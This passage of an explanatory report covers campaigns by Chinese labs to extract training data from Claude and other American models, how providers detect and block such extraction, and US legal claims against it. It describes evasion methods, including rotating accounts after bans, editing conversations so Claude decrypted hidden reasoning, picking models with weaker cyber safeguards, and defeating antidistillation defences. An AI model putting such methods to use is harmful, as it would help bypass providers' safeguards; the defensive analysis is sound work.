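| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
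| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in February. In two weeks, DeepSeek alone produced roughly 80 times its February figure. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and Anthropic did not say how long a period the February figures covered. Alibaba's total overlaps with the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

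Alibaba sought Claude's written reasoning on software engineering and other long tasks. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That was around 850 a day per account, more than the average account in the February disclosure produced in total. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

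An exchange does not necessarily become a training example. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up material it had already extracted. The number of exchanges is therefore a reasonable measure of how heavily a lab used Claude, but a poor measure of how much training data it got.

Moonshot used some of its access to answer its own customers. Over one ten-day period, it forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Kimi, then showed them Claude's answers. It saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted reasoning from them to train its models. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who were using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code.

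Xiaomi, the phone and electronics maker, saved its users' sessions with its own MiMo models and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered one model free to attract international developers whose sessions it could use. Its evidence is that most of the extraction began as the free trial was ending. That timing would also fit if Xiaomi decided to use the sessions only after it had collected a lot of useful ones.

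Real sessions are valuable to an extractor because they contain problems that customers want solved, but they also contain those customers' private information. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of end users in the traffic from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi. It had no indication that Xiaomi had exposed Americans' data, although many of the requests came through services that people in the United States and Europe commonly use.

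Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu set out to extract American models' ability to solve computer-security challenges. It first tried Anthropic's Fable but gave up after Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results. Employees then turned to another American company's leading model, and used Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says they chose these two models explicitly because they judged the safeguards weaker.

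Outsiders cannot easily check these claims. For a network of fake dating apps in the same report, Anthropic listed web domains and a network address that other investigators could look up, but it gave no such list for the extraction campaigns. Some of the details it disclosed are very specific, such as the 273 accounts through which Zhipu rotated, and a company inventing or guessing at a campaign would take a considerable risk by publishing such details. But Anthropic also competes with these labs and has lobbied for tougher policy against them, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

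By October, Anthropic had reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested new methods had cut the data extractors harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that extractors were getting 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens", which is the same reduction. The measure seems to cover Claude's reasoning but not its final answers, which are also useful for training. It also can't include extraction that Anthropic didn't detect, or old transcripts that labs buy from resellers.

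### What the companies and Beijing answered

The accused companies have mostly said nothing. None of the six in the September advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A company facing possible sanctions has good reasons to let its government respond, so their silence isn't an admission. Still, nobody has publicly offered an innocent explanation for the traffic Anthropic described.

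Chinese officials have rejected the accusations each time. The embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's AI progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

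China's Ministry of Commerce gave the longest answer, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said the allegations had no basis in fact or law and defended distillation as a neutral and common technique. It also accused the US government of using security agencies to protect a few companies' interests, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers. It did not address any particular account, date or model.

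In its July statement, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET noted the tension between these claims. Both can be true, but the second does not support the first.

The ministry also accused Washington of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models. But the ministry itself says Chinese developers make those models openly available to companies around the world, so an American company that distils one normally has the owner's permission. The ministry also called American companies' geographic restrictions unfair contract terms. That complaint is closer to the real disagreement, because Beijing doesn't accept that a provider should be able to refuse customers on such broad grounds. Johnson describes a different charge of hypocrisy from critics in the United States, who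 say the American labs built their own models largely from other people's writing and took almost all of it without consent or payment.

### How far the labs are "state-linked"

The September advisory says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that awareness does not mean the government directed the campaigns, and that the agencies called even awareness only likely. The agencies did not say which officials knew or how they reached that conclusion.

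A lab may also have ties to the state that are unrelated to extraction. It could have state shareholders or public funding, sell to the armed forces, or be subject to laws that require it to cooperate with the state. These ties differ from lab to lab, and public evidence on them is patchy.

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a private hedge fund. Alibaba's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, which, as Anthropic told lawmakers, makes it accountable to American investors and regulators. Public money is easier to find at two smaller labs. Funds backed by the city of Hangzhou invested in Zhipu in March 2025, and a state-owned Shanghai investment company took part in StepFun's funding round in December 2024. Chinese cities invest in many technology companies, so these stakes are weak evidence of who decides how a lab collects its data. Neither the advisory nor Anthropic's September report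 makes the case that a state shareholder controls Moonshot, MiniMax or Xiaomi.

There is more evidence of military interest, especially in DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, found dozens of procurement documents over six months in 2025 explicitly requesting tools based on DeepSeek's models. They came from a platform run by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown saw, and neither DeepSeek nor the defence ministry answered its questions, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

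Even if every tender is genuine, the tenders show that the PLA wants to use DeepSeek's models, not that DeepSeek works for the PLA. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a defence contractor can build a product on them without DeepSeek's involvement or knowledge. Calling DeepSeek a military supplier would require a contract with the company itself or evidence that its staff helped.

The same caution applies to Alibaba. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that CSET researchers have seen PLA requests to deploy models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and the speech-technology company iFlytek. The only evidence for Moonshot is a single user of its Kimi model, who Anthropic judges was likely affiliated with the PLA. That user was a customer, which is not evidence of a military contract.

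CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"* examines Chinese military purchasing on a much larger scale, drawing on thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. It finds demand for AI in every domain of warfare. The requests describe what the armed forces wanted to buy but do not specify how suppliers should train their models, and nearly all of them predate the campaigns that Anthropic describes.

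CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 organisations that supply AI to the PLA. Close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts. Private ownership therefore doesn't rule out military work. If one of the accused labs turned out to have a military contract, that would be fairly ordinary and would not show that the state ran the lab.

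Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. All eight labs are therefore state-linked in the sense Anthropic's ownership rule uses, which is that the state can compel them. But the law is very weak evidence that the state ordered the extraction, because it applies equally to Chinese companies that never used Claude.

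Some of Anthropic's own findings count against close state direction. The requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude included surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities. DeepSeek forwarded work from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force, including a tool that checked people's movements against police records. A government directing these campaigns would hardly want its police and military data on an American company's servers. Officials may still have known that the labs were extracting from American models without knowing that the labs were also sending the government's data to American companies.

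## How providers detect and block extraction

A ban on extraction cannot by itself stop a customer who lies, so a provider has to recognise extraction in its own traffic. The simplest method, limiting how much each account can use, works badly. The accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each, or 22 a day if the campaigns lasted a month. A limit low enough to stop that would also block many programmers who use Claude at work, and an extractor could get around it by opening more accounts.

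### Judging accounts together

Providers look for groups of accounts that behave like a single customer. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing, which suggested that DeepSeek was spreading one workload across them. Each of these signs can be innocent on its own. Colleagues may share a company credit card, and thousands of strangers may copy the same prompt from a tutorial. But coincidence is unlikely if 300 apparently unconnected accounts share five cards and all ask for the same kind of reasoned data analysis.

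CNAS sorts the evidence of extraction into four types: the content of prompts, the customer's identity, the network the requests come from and behaviour over time. A proxy reseller can disguise most of this by supplying false identities, rerouting connections and mixing in other people's requests. It can't hide the prompts, because the model can't answer without them. According to Semafor, OpenAI told Congress in February that it uses machine learning and human reviewers to find users who are scoring its models' responses, trying to extract reasoning or generating large amounts of synthetic data. Honest developers do some of these things too, so it makes sense to have people review the results.

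Closing a reseller's accounts raises its costs but doesn't necessarily put it out of business. CNAS found that CloseAI, a large Chinese reseller, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

### How accurate a detector can be

AI companies keep the details of their detectors private, so outsiders have to rely on academic work for error rates. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic*, tested a detector that compares whole batches of prompts, since a single extraction prompt often looks harmless. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a batch of new prompts with a batch of past prompts from ordinary customers, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

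MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the ordinary batch − 2 × average similarity between the two batches

If the new batch is ordinary too, the three averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. If all three are 0.3, for example, the score is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. A batch of repetitive extraction prompts might have an internal similarity of 0.5 and a similarity to the ordinary batch of only 0.2, which gives 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The detector raises an alarm when the score is higher than 95% of the scores from comparing ordinary batches with each other, so setting the threshold requires no examples of extraction.

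Liu and colleagues used prompts from four published extraction methods, which they paired with normal prompts in fourteen combinations. Each batch held 1,500 prompts.

| Extraction prompts in the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The false-alarm rate matters a lot for large providers. A company that handles 15 million prompts a day would check 10,000 batches of 1,500 prompts and get about 30 false alarms. Another method caught more of the batches with 5% extraction prompts (70.5%), but it also flagged 14.2% of ordinary batches, which would mean 1,420 false alarms a day. Even 30 would take some work, because an alarm shows only that something in the batch is unusual, and an analyst still has to find out who sent the prompts.

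The detector needs large batches. In a test on five of the combinations, it caught 74.4% of the 5% batches when they held 1,500 prompts but only 1.2% when they held 100. A provider could catch more extraction by grouping accounts that share payment details or timing and running the detector on each group, where extraction prompts would make up a larger share of the total.

The method also depends on a clean sample of ordinary traffic. When extraction prompts made up 5% of that sample, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of ordinary batches. A provider that has failed to notice extraction for months could easily have a contaminated sample.

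Extractors can try to make their prompts look more ordinary. In one test, this reduced detection of the 5% batches from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. That is encouraging for providers, though Liu and colleagues tried only two such strategies on one task. The study's prompts came from public collections of text such as film reviews, encyclopedia entries and medical questions, which don't much resemble long coding sessions with Claude. A real provider would also have payment and timing data that the detector didn't use. Because of these differences, a provider's error rates could be lower or higher than the published ones.

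### Making the answers less useful

Providers can also change what customers receive, most commonly by withholding the model's reasoning. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning and that Anthropic did the same with Claude 4. Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, probably because it feared distillation, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in the newsletter Interconnects. In some cases Anthropic's API returns an empty field where the reasoning would be, but customers still pay for the reasoning.

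A less visible approach is to restrict access to token probabilities. Before producing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Many APIs once returned some of these probabilities, which contain more information about the model than the chosen token does. Providers have since restricted them, partly to prevent extraction.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much this protects. They trained a small Qwen3 model on school maths problems until it solved 44.6% of a test, up from 4.0%, then tried to transfer the improvement to a copy of the original model. They measured success as the share of the improvement that the copy gained:

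recovery = (copy's score − original score) ÷ (trained model's score − original score)

Training on scores for only the likeliest tokens gave 12% recovery, and training on scores for the whole vocabulary gave 56%. Training on the text the model generated gave 96%, equivalent to solving about 43% of the test. Restricting access to probabilities therefore blocks a weaker method of extraction but not the strongest one. But the experiment's conditions favored the extractor, because the copy started from the same base model as its target and the generated text included worked solutions, which commercial providers now tend to hide.

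A more ambitious defence is to make the model's output less useful as training data. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues published in 2025, shifts the model towards tokens that should harm a student model trained on them. In one range of settings, it cut the student's accuracy by about 40% but also cut the protected model's own accuracy by about 20%, a loss few paying customers would accept.

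Libon and colleagues found that even this protection depended on assuming a weak attacker. They argue that nobody can judge such a defence without stating how many queries the attacker can make, how many different prompts they have and what the API lets them do. The original test assumed an attacker who asked each question once and trained on the answers unchanged. When Libon and colleagues repeated the test with 5,231 maths problems, basic cleaning of the answers recovered much of the student model's lost accuracy. At the three mildest settings, cleaning the answers and doubling the number of queries recovered almost all of it.

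It is reasonable to assume that an extractor can make those extra queries. If the defence makes a model wrong more often, honest customers will also have to ask again, and a provider that lets them do so gives an extractor the same opportunity.

Letting customers write the beginning of the model's reply also made the defence nearly useless across the whole range of settings, if the attacker could make enough queries. Anthropic removed that feature from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Libon and colleagues also describe a leak of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which revealed that the API silently added fake tool definitions to some sessions. A model trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

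In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) try to avoid harming ordinary customers by changing only the random numbers a model uses to choose among likely words. The provider sorts prompts by topic and uses one set of random numbers for every account's first prompt on a topic, another for every account's second, and so on. A person with one account still gets fresh random numbers each time and notices no difference. An extractor who asks similar questions from hundreds of accounts gets many similar answers, which are much less useful as training data.

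In the simplest version of the theory, when K accounts each collect T answers, the student model's error normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). Under the defence it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, because the extra accounts add nothing new. With 100 accounts, the error would be about ten times larger than without the defence.

The measured effect was smaller. Diao and colleagues used a large Qwen model to generate answers to ten versions of each maths or coding problem, then trained smaller models on those answers.

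| Test | Student | Score before training | After normal answers | After defended answers | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH (competition maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval (coding) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

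Every student model still improved considerably. Asking ten versions of each problem also favours this defence, because the defence relies on different accounts sending similar prompts. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that it would be less effective against an extractor whose prompts cover many topics.

### New checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

By its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Later that year, it made Claude's hidden reasoning harder to recover.

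With each new message to Claude over Anthropic's API, the customer's software sends back the earlier conversation, including Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks" that the customer can store but not read. As Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains, someone who edited the part of the conversation before a block could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to let Claude answer without that reasoning.

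The check applies to every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there, but the exemption presumably makes older accounts more valuable to resellers. The check also covers Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It doesn't require identifying the customer, which is useful on platforms where Anthropic may not know who that is.

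On several of the newest models, a thinking block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. An extractor who loses an account can't continue from its saved reasoning in an unlinked one, so closing an account does more lasting damage than before. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation, some models also can't use reasoning from others. For example, Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Fable 5.1.

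None of this protects Claude's final answers. An extractor can still collect finished code or use Claude to grade another model's work.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on identity. In April 2025 it announced that organisations would need a government-issued ID to use some future models through its API, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*). Some products and models now require checks on the business, a person's identity or both, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. For a business check, the company asks for details such as the legal name and address in official records. An extractor with a few genuine-looking companies could still get through, but replacing each one after a ban would be slower and more expensive than opening another email account.

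The Taipei Times noted that OpenAI's February memo to Congress suggested its defences had not eliminated the problem. OpenAI sent the memo ten months after it announced the ID requirement, though the requirement covered only some models.

### What honest users pay

Preserved thinking causes trouble for developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons. Their software may shorten a long history to save money, add a reminder or change the available tools halfway through a task. Anthropic offers replacements for these edits, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them. If they let the API drop the reasoning instead, Claude may produce significantly more tokens, which they have to pay for.

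Detectors can also flag legitimate users. In *Account Deactivation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the maker of an iPhone chat app complained that OpenAI had closed their account for "Distillation" and had not answered an appeal after four days. The app sent all its users' questions through one server, which might have looked suspicious. The post gives only the developer's side, and one complaint can't show how common such mistakes are. But it shows why a quick appeal matters to a small business that depends on one supplier.

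In *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, another developer objected to handing over a government ID just to use features such as reasoning summaries, and argued that the checks clearly hadn't slowed DeepSeek down.

Researchers lose useful material when providers hide reasoning traces. Interconnects notes that prominent early research on reasoning used the traces Gemini once showed. Researchers who test models also tend to send thousands of similar prompts, which is the pattern detectors look for. Diao and colleagues warn that their defence would give less varied answers to academics who run large evaluations from many accounts, and recommend that providers offer approved access without it. That seems a sensible condition for any of these defences, although providers would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

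### Sharing evidence between competitors

An extractor can divide its requests among several providers, or reach one model through both its developer and a cloud company. Each company then sees only part of the campaign. The developer may see very little of what customers do with its model on a cloud platform. CNAS notes that Amazon, for example, promises customers not to share their inputs or the models' outputs with model providers. Model routers such as OpenRouter can also hide the original customer from all of these companies.

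OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about extraction through the Frontier Model Forum, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Anthropic also sends technical indicators to cloud companies and the authorities. CNAS wants the Forum to admit xAI, which was not a member in June, and to let American routing services join the information sharing.

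CNAS proposes that members share hashes of suspicious prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text, and companies can compare hashes without seeing each other's text. Social media companies already share hashes of terrorist material. Extractors rarely send identical prompts, and an ordinary hash changes completely if one letter of the text changes, so the companies would need a kind of hash that gives similar codes to similar prompts.

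The government may know things the companies don't, such as who controls a fraudulent account. In its April memorandum, the White House promised to tell AI companies about extractors' identities and tactics. CNAS suggests that the NSA supply most of this information in unclassified form, since few AI companies have staff with security clearances.

Antitrust law makes the companies cautious about sharing information with each other, because competitors who exchange information about customers and then turn the same ones away can look like a cartel. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that sharing remained limited because companies were unsure what the existing guidance allowed.

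Just Security replies that narrow sharing of security information would probably be lawful under the "rule of reason", in which a court weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission similarly said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information should not raise antitrust concerns. That information was technical and limited, and it did not include prices. Congress added an explicit antitrust exemption in 2015.

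This is a good argument for sharing a list of fraudulent accounts. It would be a much weaker argument for an agreement to refuse all Chinese-owned customers, because no company needs such an agreement to detect extraction. The 2015 law is also a poor fit for extraction, which usually involves misuse of a paid service rather than malware or a break-in. The Law Reform Institute has asked the two agencies for new guidance, and Just Security recommends that Congress follow that guidance with a statutory exemption. A statute would give firmer protection, since an agency's promise not to object doesn't stop a private company from suing.

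The Stored Communications Act also restricts when providers may disclose customers' messages and records, and antitrust guidance would not settle how it applies. The act lets a provider disclose them to protect its own rights or property, but it is unclear whether this exception covers regular sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the agencies to confirm that companies may exchange account indicators, network origins and hashed prompts. The agencies can only clarify the existing exceptions, so if those are too narrow, Congress would have to amend the act.

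## What an AI company can claim in court

A company that can't stop extraction by closing accounts can try suing. American labs have accused Chinese competitors of extraction in blog posts, letters to Congress and the press, but by early December 2026 none appears to have sued one over it. Most available claims are stronger against the reseller that holds the accounts than against the Chinese lab that uses the answers, and a judgment against the lab would be hard to collect in China.

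A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty with each claim. A lab in Beijing wants a million answers from an American company's closed model. It pays a reseller in Singapore, which opens accounts under invented names, accepts the terms of service and forwards the lab's prompts. The lab then trains a competing model on the answers.

### Breach of contract

The company has to show that it had a contract with the defendant, that it kept its own side of the contract, that the defendant broke it and that the breach caused a loss.

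Most of a contract claim against the reseller is easy to prove. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), American courts generally enforce online terms that a user must click to accept, and opening a Claude account requires that click. The reseller broke the ban on resale when it made its first sale.

The lab did not accept the terms of service, and a contract binds only the parties to it. How much this protects the lab depends on how it got the model's answers.

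| How the lab gets the answers | Who accepted the terms | Contract claim against the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Its employees open accounts under a false company name | The lab, through its employees | Direct |
| It secretly controls the reseller | The reseller | Possible, if a court treats the reseller as the lab's agent |
| It pays an independent reseller to forward prompts | The reseller | Weak |
| It buys old transcripts from a data vendor | Whoever held the original accounts | Probably none |

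Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company fits the second row, and its allegation that SenseTime bought transcripts fits the fourth.

If a lab used an independent reseller, the company could accuse the lab of tortious interference, which means knowingly causing someone else to break a contract. The lab would have difficulty denying that it knew about the terms, since avoiding them is the reason to use a reseller. But it could argue that it didn't cause the breach, because the reseller was already breaking the terms for thousands of other customers.

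Damages are a problem even against the reseller. Suppose the million answers would have cost $50,000 at the official price of five cents each, and the reseller paid the company $10,000 for the subscriptions it used. The obvious loss is the $40,000 difference. The company is more worried about customers who might leave for the lab's new model, but to recover that lost revenue it would have to prove how many left because of these particular answers. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be hard to establish and unlikely to protect the company's real interest.

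A court order to stop may therefore be worth more than the money. LinkedIn sued hiQ, a data-analytics company that had collected information from its members' profiles, and a district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended in 2022 with an agreed judgment of $500,000 and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). But hiQ was an American company and couldn't easily ignore an American court.

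### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

An AI company may lose even if it proves a clear breach of contract. Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act displaces, or "pre-empts", state-law claims that are in substance copyright claims. A ban on training with a model's answers looks rather like a ban on copying them.

Courts usually ask whether the claim includes an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement. They disagree about whether a contract is enough, as the law firm Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) explains. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, held that a simple contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright. Many courts follow that ruling.

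The Second Circuit, in New York, took the opposite approach in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own copyright in the lyrics, and the court rejected its contract claim as an attempt to control copying. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost exactly the same situation, because AI companies probably don't own their models' answers either. The lack of copyright protection for the answers doesn't help the company, because several courts have applied pre-emption to unprotected material too, since otherwise a contract could restore the control that Congress chose not to give.

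*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) reached a similar result on different grounds. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. X sued for breach of its terms, among other things. Judge William Alsup, in California, decided that X's claims conflicted with the purposes of copyright law because X was trying to block the use of posts that its users owned, deny others the defence of fair use and restrict material that Congress had left free for anyone to use.

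That ruling threatens the clause against competing models, but its reach may be limited. Guy Rub, a law professor, welcomed it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. He called it one of very few rulings to use this approach, and noted that the approach avoids many Ninth Circuit decisions that had refused to find contract claims pre-empted. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

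The best recent precedent for an AI company is a ruling against Anthropic in a suit brought by Reddit. Reddit sued in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic argued that Reddit's contract and other state-law claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to a California state court. She found that Reddit's user agreement imposed duties beyond those in the Copyright Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026). She also let the claim for interference with Reddit's contracts survive. The decision settled which court should hear the case, and Reddit still has to prove its allegations.

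In the Beijing example, the company would have a better chance if it sued mainly over resale, false identities and access from an unsupported region. The rules against these limit who may use the service, while the training clause limits what people may do with text they already have. The facts also differ from those in Bright Data, where X's posts were already public. Here, the model produced its answers only because a customer with an account asked for them. A claim for unpaid fees would be safer still, because courts are less likely to find a promise to pay pre-empted.

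### Henderson and Lemley's wider argument

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think AI companies' terms of use may be largely unenforceable. They argue that the companies probably own no copyright in their models' answers and perhaps none in the weights, which leaves little to license. In their view, contract claims then risk pre-emption, and the computer-fraud and copyright-circumvention statutes don't provide a substitute. They wrote in 2025 that no model developer had tried to enforce such terms with monetary penalties or an injunction, though some accounts had been suspended.

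Henderson and Lemley think courts would be least willing to enforce bans on competition. A company can usually choose its customers, but courts are more suspicious when it makes customers promise not to compete. They cite a case in which a court allowed an antitrust complaint to proceed against LinkedIn for allegedly giving better access to businesses that made such promises. They expect courts to be more willing to enforce terms against uses such as impersonation, because those terms protect people from harm. They would still prefer that legislators decide which uses of AI are wrong, since private terms can also discourage honest research.

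The argument is persuasive for a customer who uses their own account, pays the full price and later trains a small model on the answers, but less so for the Singapore reseller. Henderson and Lemley suggest that someone who runs queries for a third party often wouldn't break the terms, because AI companies generally don't restrict sharing. But Anthropic's current commercial terms forbid both resale and helping others to build competing models. The Reddit ruling also counts against the argument, though it came from a trial court and a higher court could disagree.

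A company also does not need an enforceable contract to close an account. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company can refuse service, so it would mostly keep that power even if courts accepted their argument in full.

### The labs' own training data

Henderson and Lemley, like other American critics, also accuse the labs of a double standard. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) quotes them as seeing "a certain hypocrisy" in the labs' defending training on the public's data as fair use while trying to stop others from doing the same.

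Anthropic is an awkward plaintiff because it has itself been accused of stealing intellectual property. Fortune (2026) reported that it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books. In August 2026, units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, alleging one of history's largest and "most blatant" ongoing thefts of intellectual property, according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026).

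A lab could fairly answer that reading public web pages is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names. But Reddit accuses Anthropic of bypassing technical safeguards and misrepresenting its compliance, which sounds much closer to what Anthropic says about the Chinese labs.

The objection wouldn't automatically defeat a lawsuit, because one party's bad conduct towards authors doesn't usually excuse another party's breach of a separate contract. It may matter more in practice, because a lab that wins a strong ruling for website terms makes it easier for Reddit and others to enforce their terms against it. Henderson and Lemley think Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain more than they lost if courts held that most restrictions on scraping are pre-empted.

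### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. A company can sue under the Act if it suffered at least $5,000 in qualifying losses within a year. Staff time spent investigating and responding to the access can count, so a large extraction campaign would probably meet the threshold.

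The harder part is showing that access was unauthorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database, against his department's rules. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database and his reason for using it didn't matter under the law. A customer who has a valid account but breaks the training clause is in much the same position.

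The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) further narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by holding that collecting data from public pages isn't access "without authorization". The ruling is less helpful to someone extracting a closed model, because the model's API requires a login. Henderson and Lemley accept that sharing passwords to avoid payment might violate the CFAA, which might cover some resellers who divide one subscription among many users.

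*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is more useful to an AI company. Power Ventures ran a website that used Facebook members' accounts with their permission. Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures carried on from other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms did not by itself make the access unauthorised, but that continuing after the letter did.

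So evading a ban is clearer evidence of unauthorised access than lying about identity. No court appears to have decided whether a false name on an AI account makes all its use unauthorised. If the company identifies the Singapore reseller, tells it to stop and later finds it back under another name, the case looks much like Power Ventures. The claim is less clear if the company has only closed an account in an invented name, because the reseller could say that the company never banned the real business behind it. A formal letter to each lab and reseller the company can identify would cost very little and could make a later claim much stronger.

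A 2026 decision makes it harder to say who accessed the computer. Perplexity makes a browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out, then sued. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (Jones Day, 2026) describes how a judge relied on *Power Ventures* to block the assistant in March. The Ninth Circuit reversed that result in August. According to Ropes & Gray, it held that Amazon was accessed by the user and not by Perplexity, whose servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

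The reseller couldn't rely on that difference, because its servers send prompts directly to the AI company. The Beijing lab might be able to, since its computers contact only the reseller. The AI company would then have to show that the reseller acted for the lab or conspired with it. But the court stressed that its decision was narrow, and a judge might see little resemblance between a shopper's browser and a service built to hide its customers.

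### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that gives its owner an advantage because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The act defines improper means to include theft and misrepresentation but exclude reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it.

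This is a problem because the company sells its model's answers to almost anyone in a supported country. The reseller lied to get them, but an honest customer could have asked the same questions.

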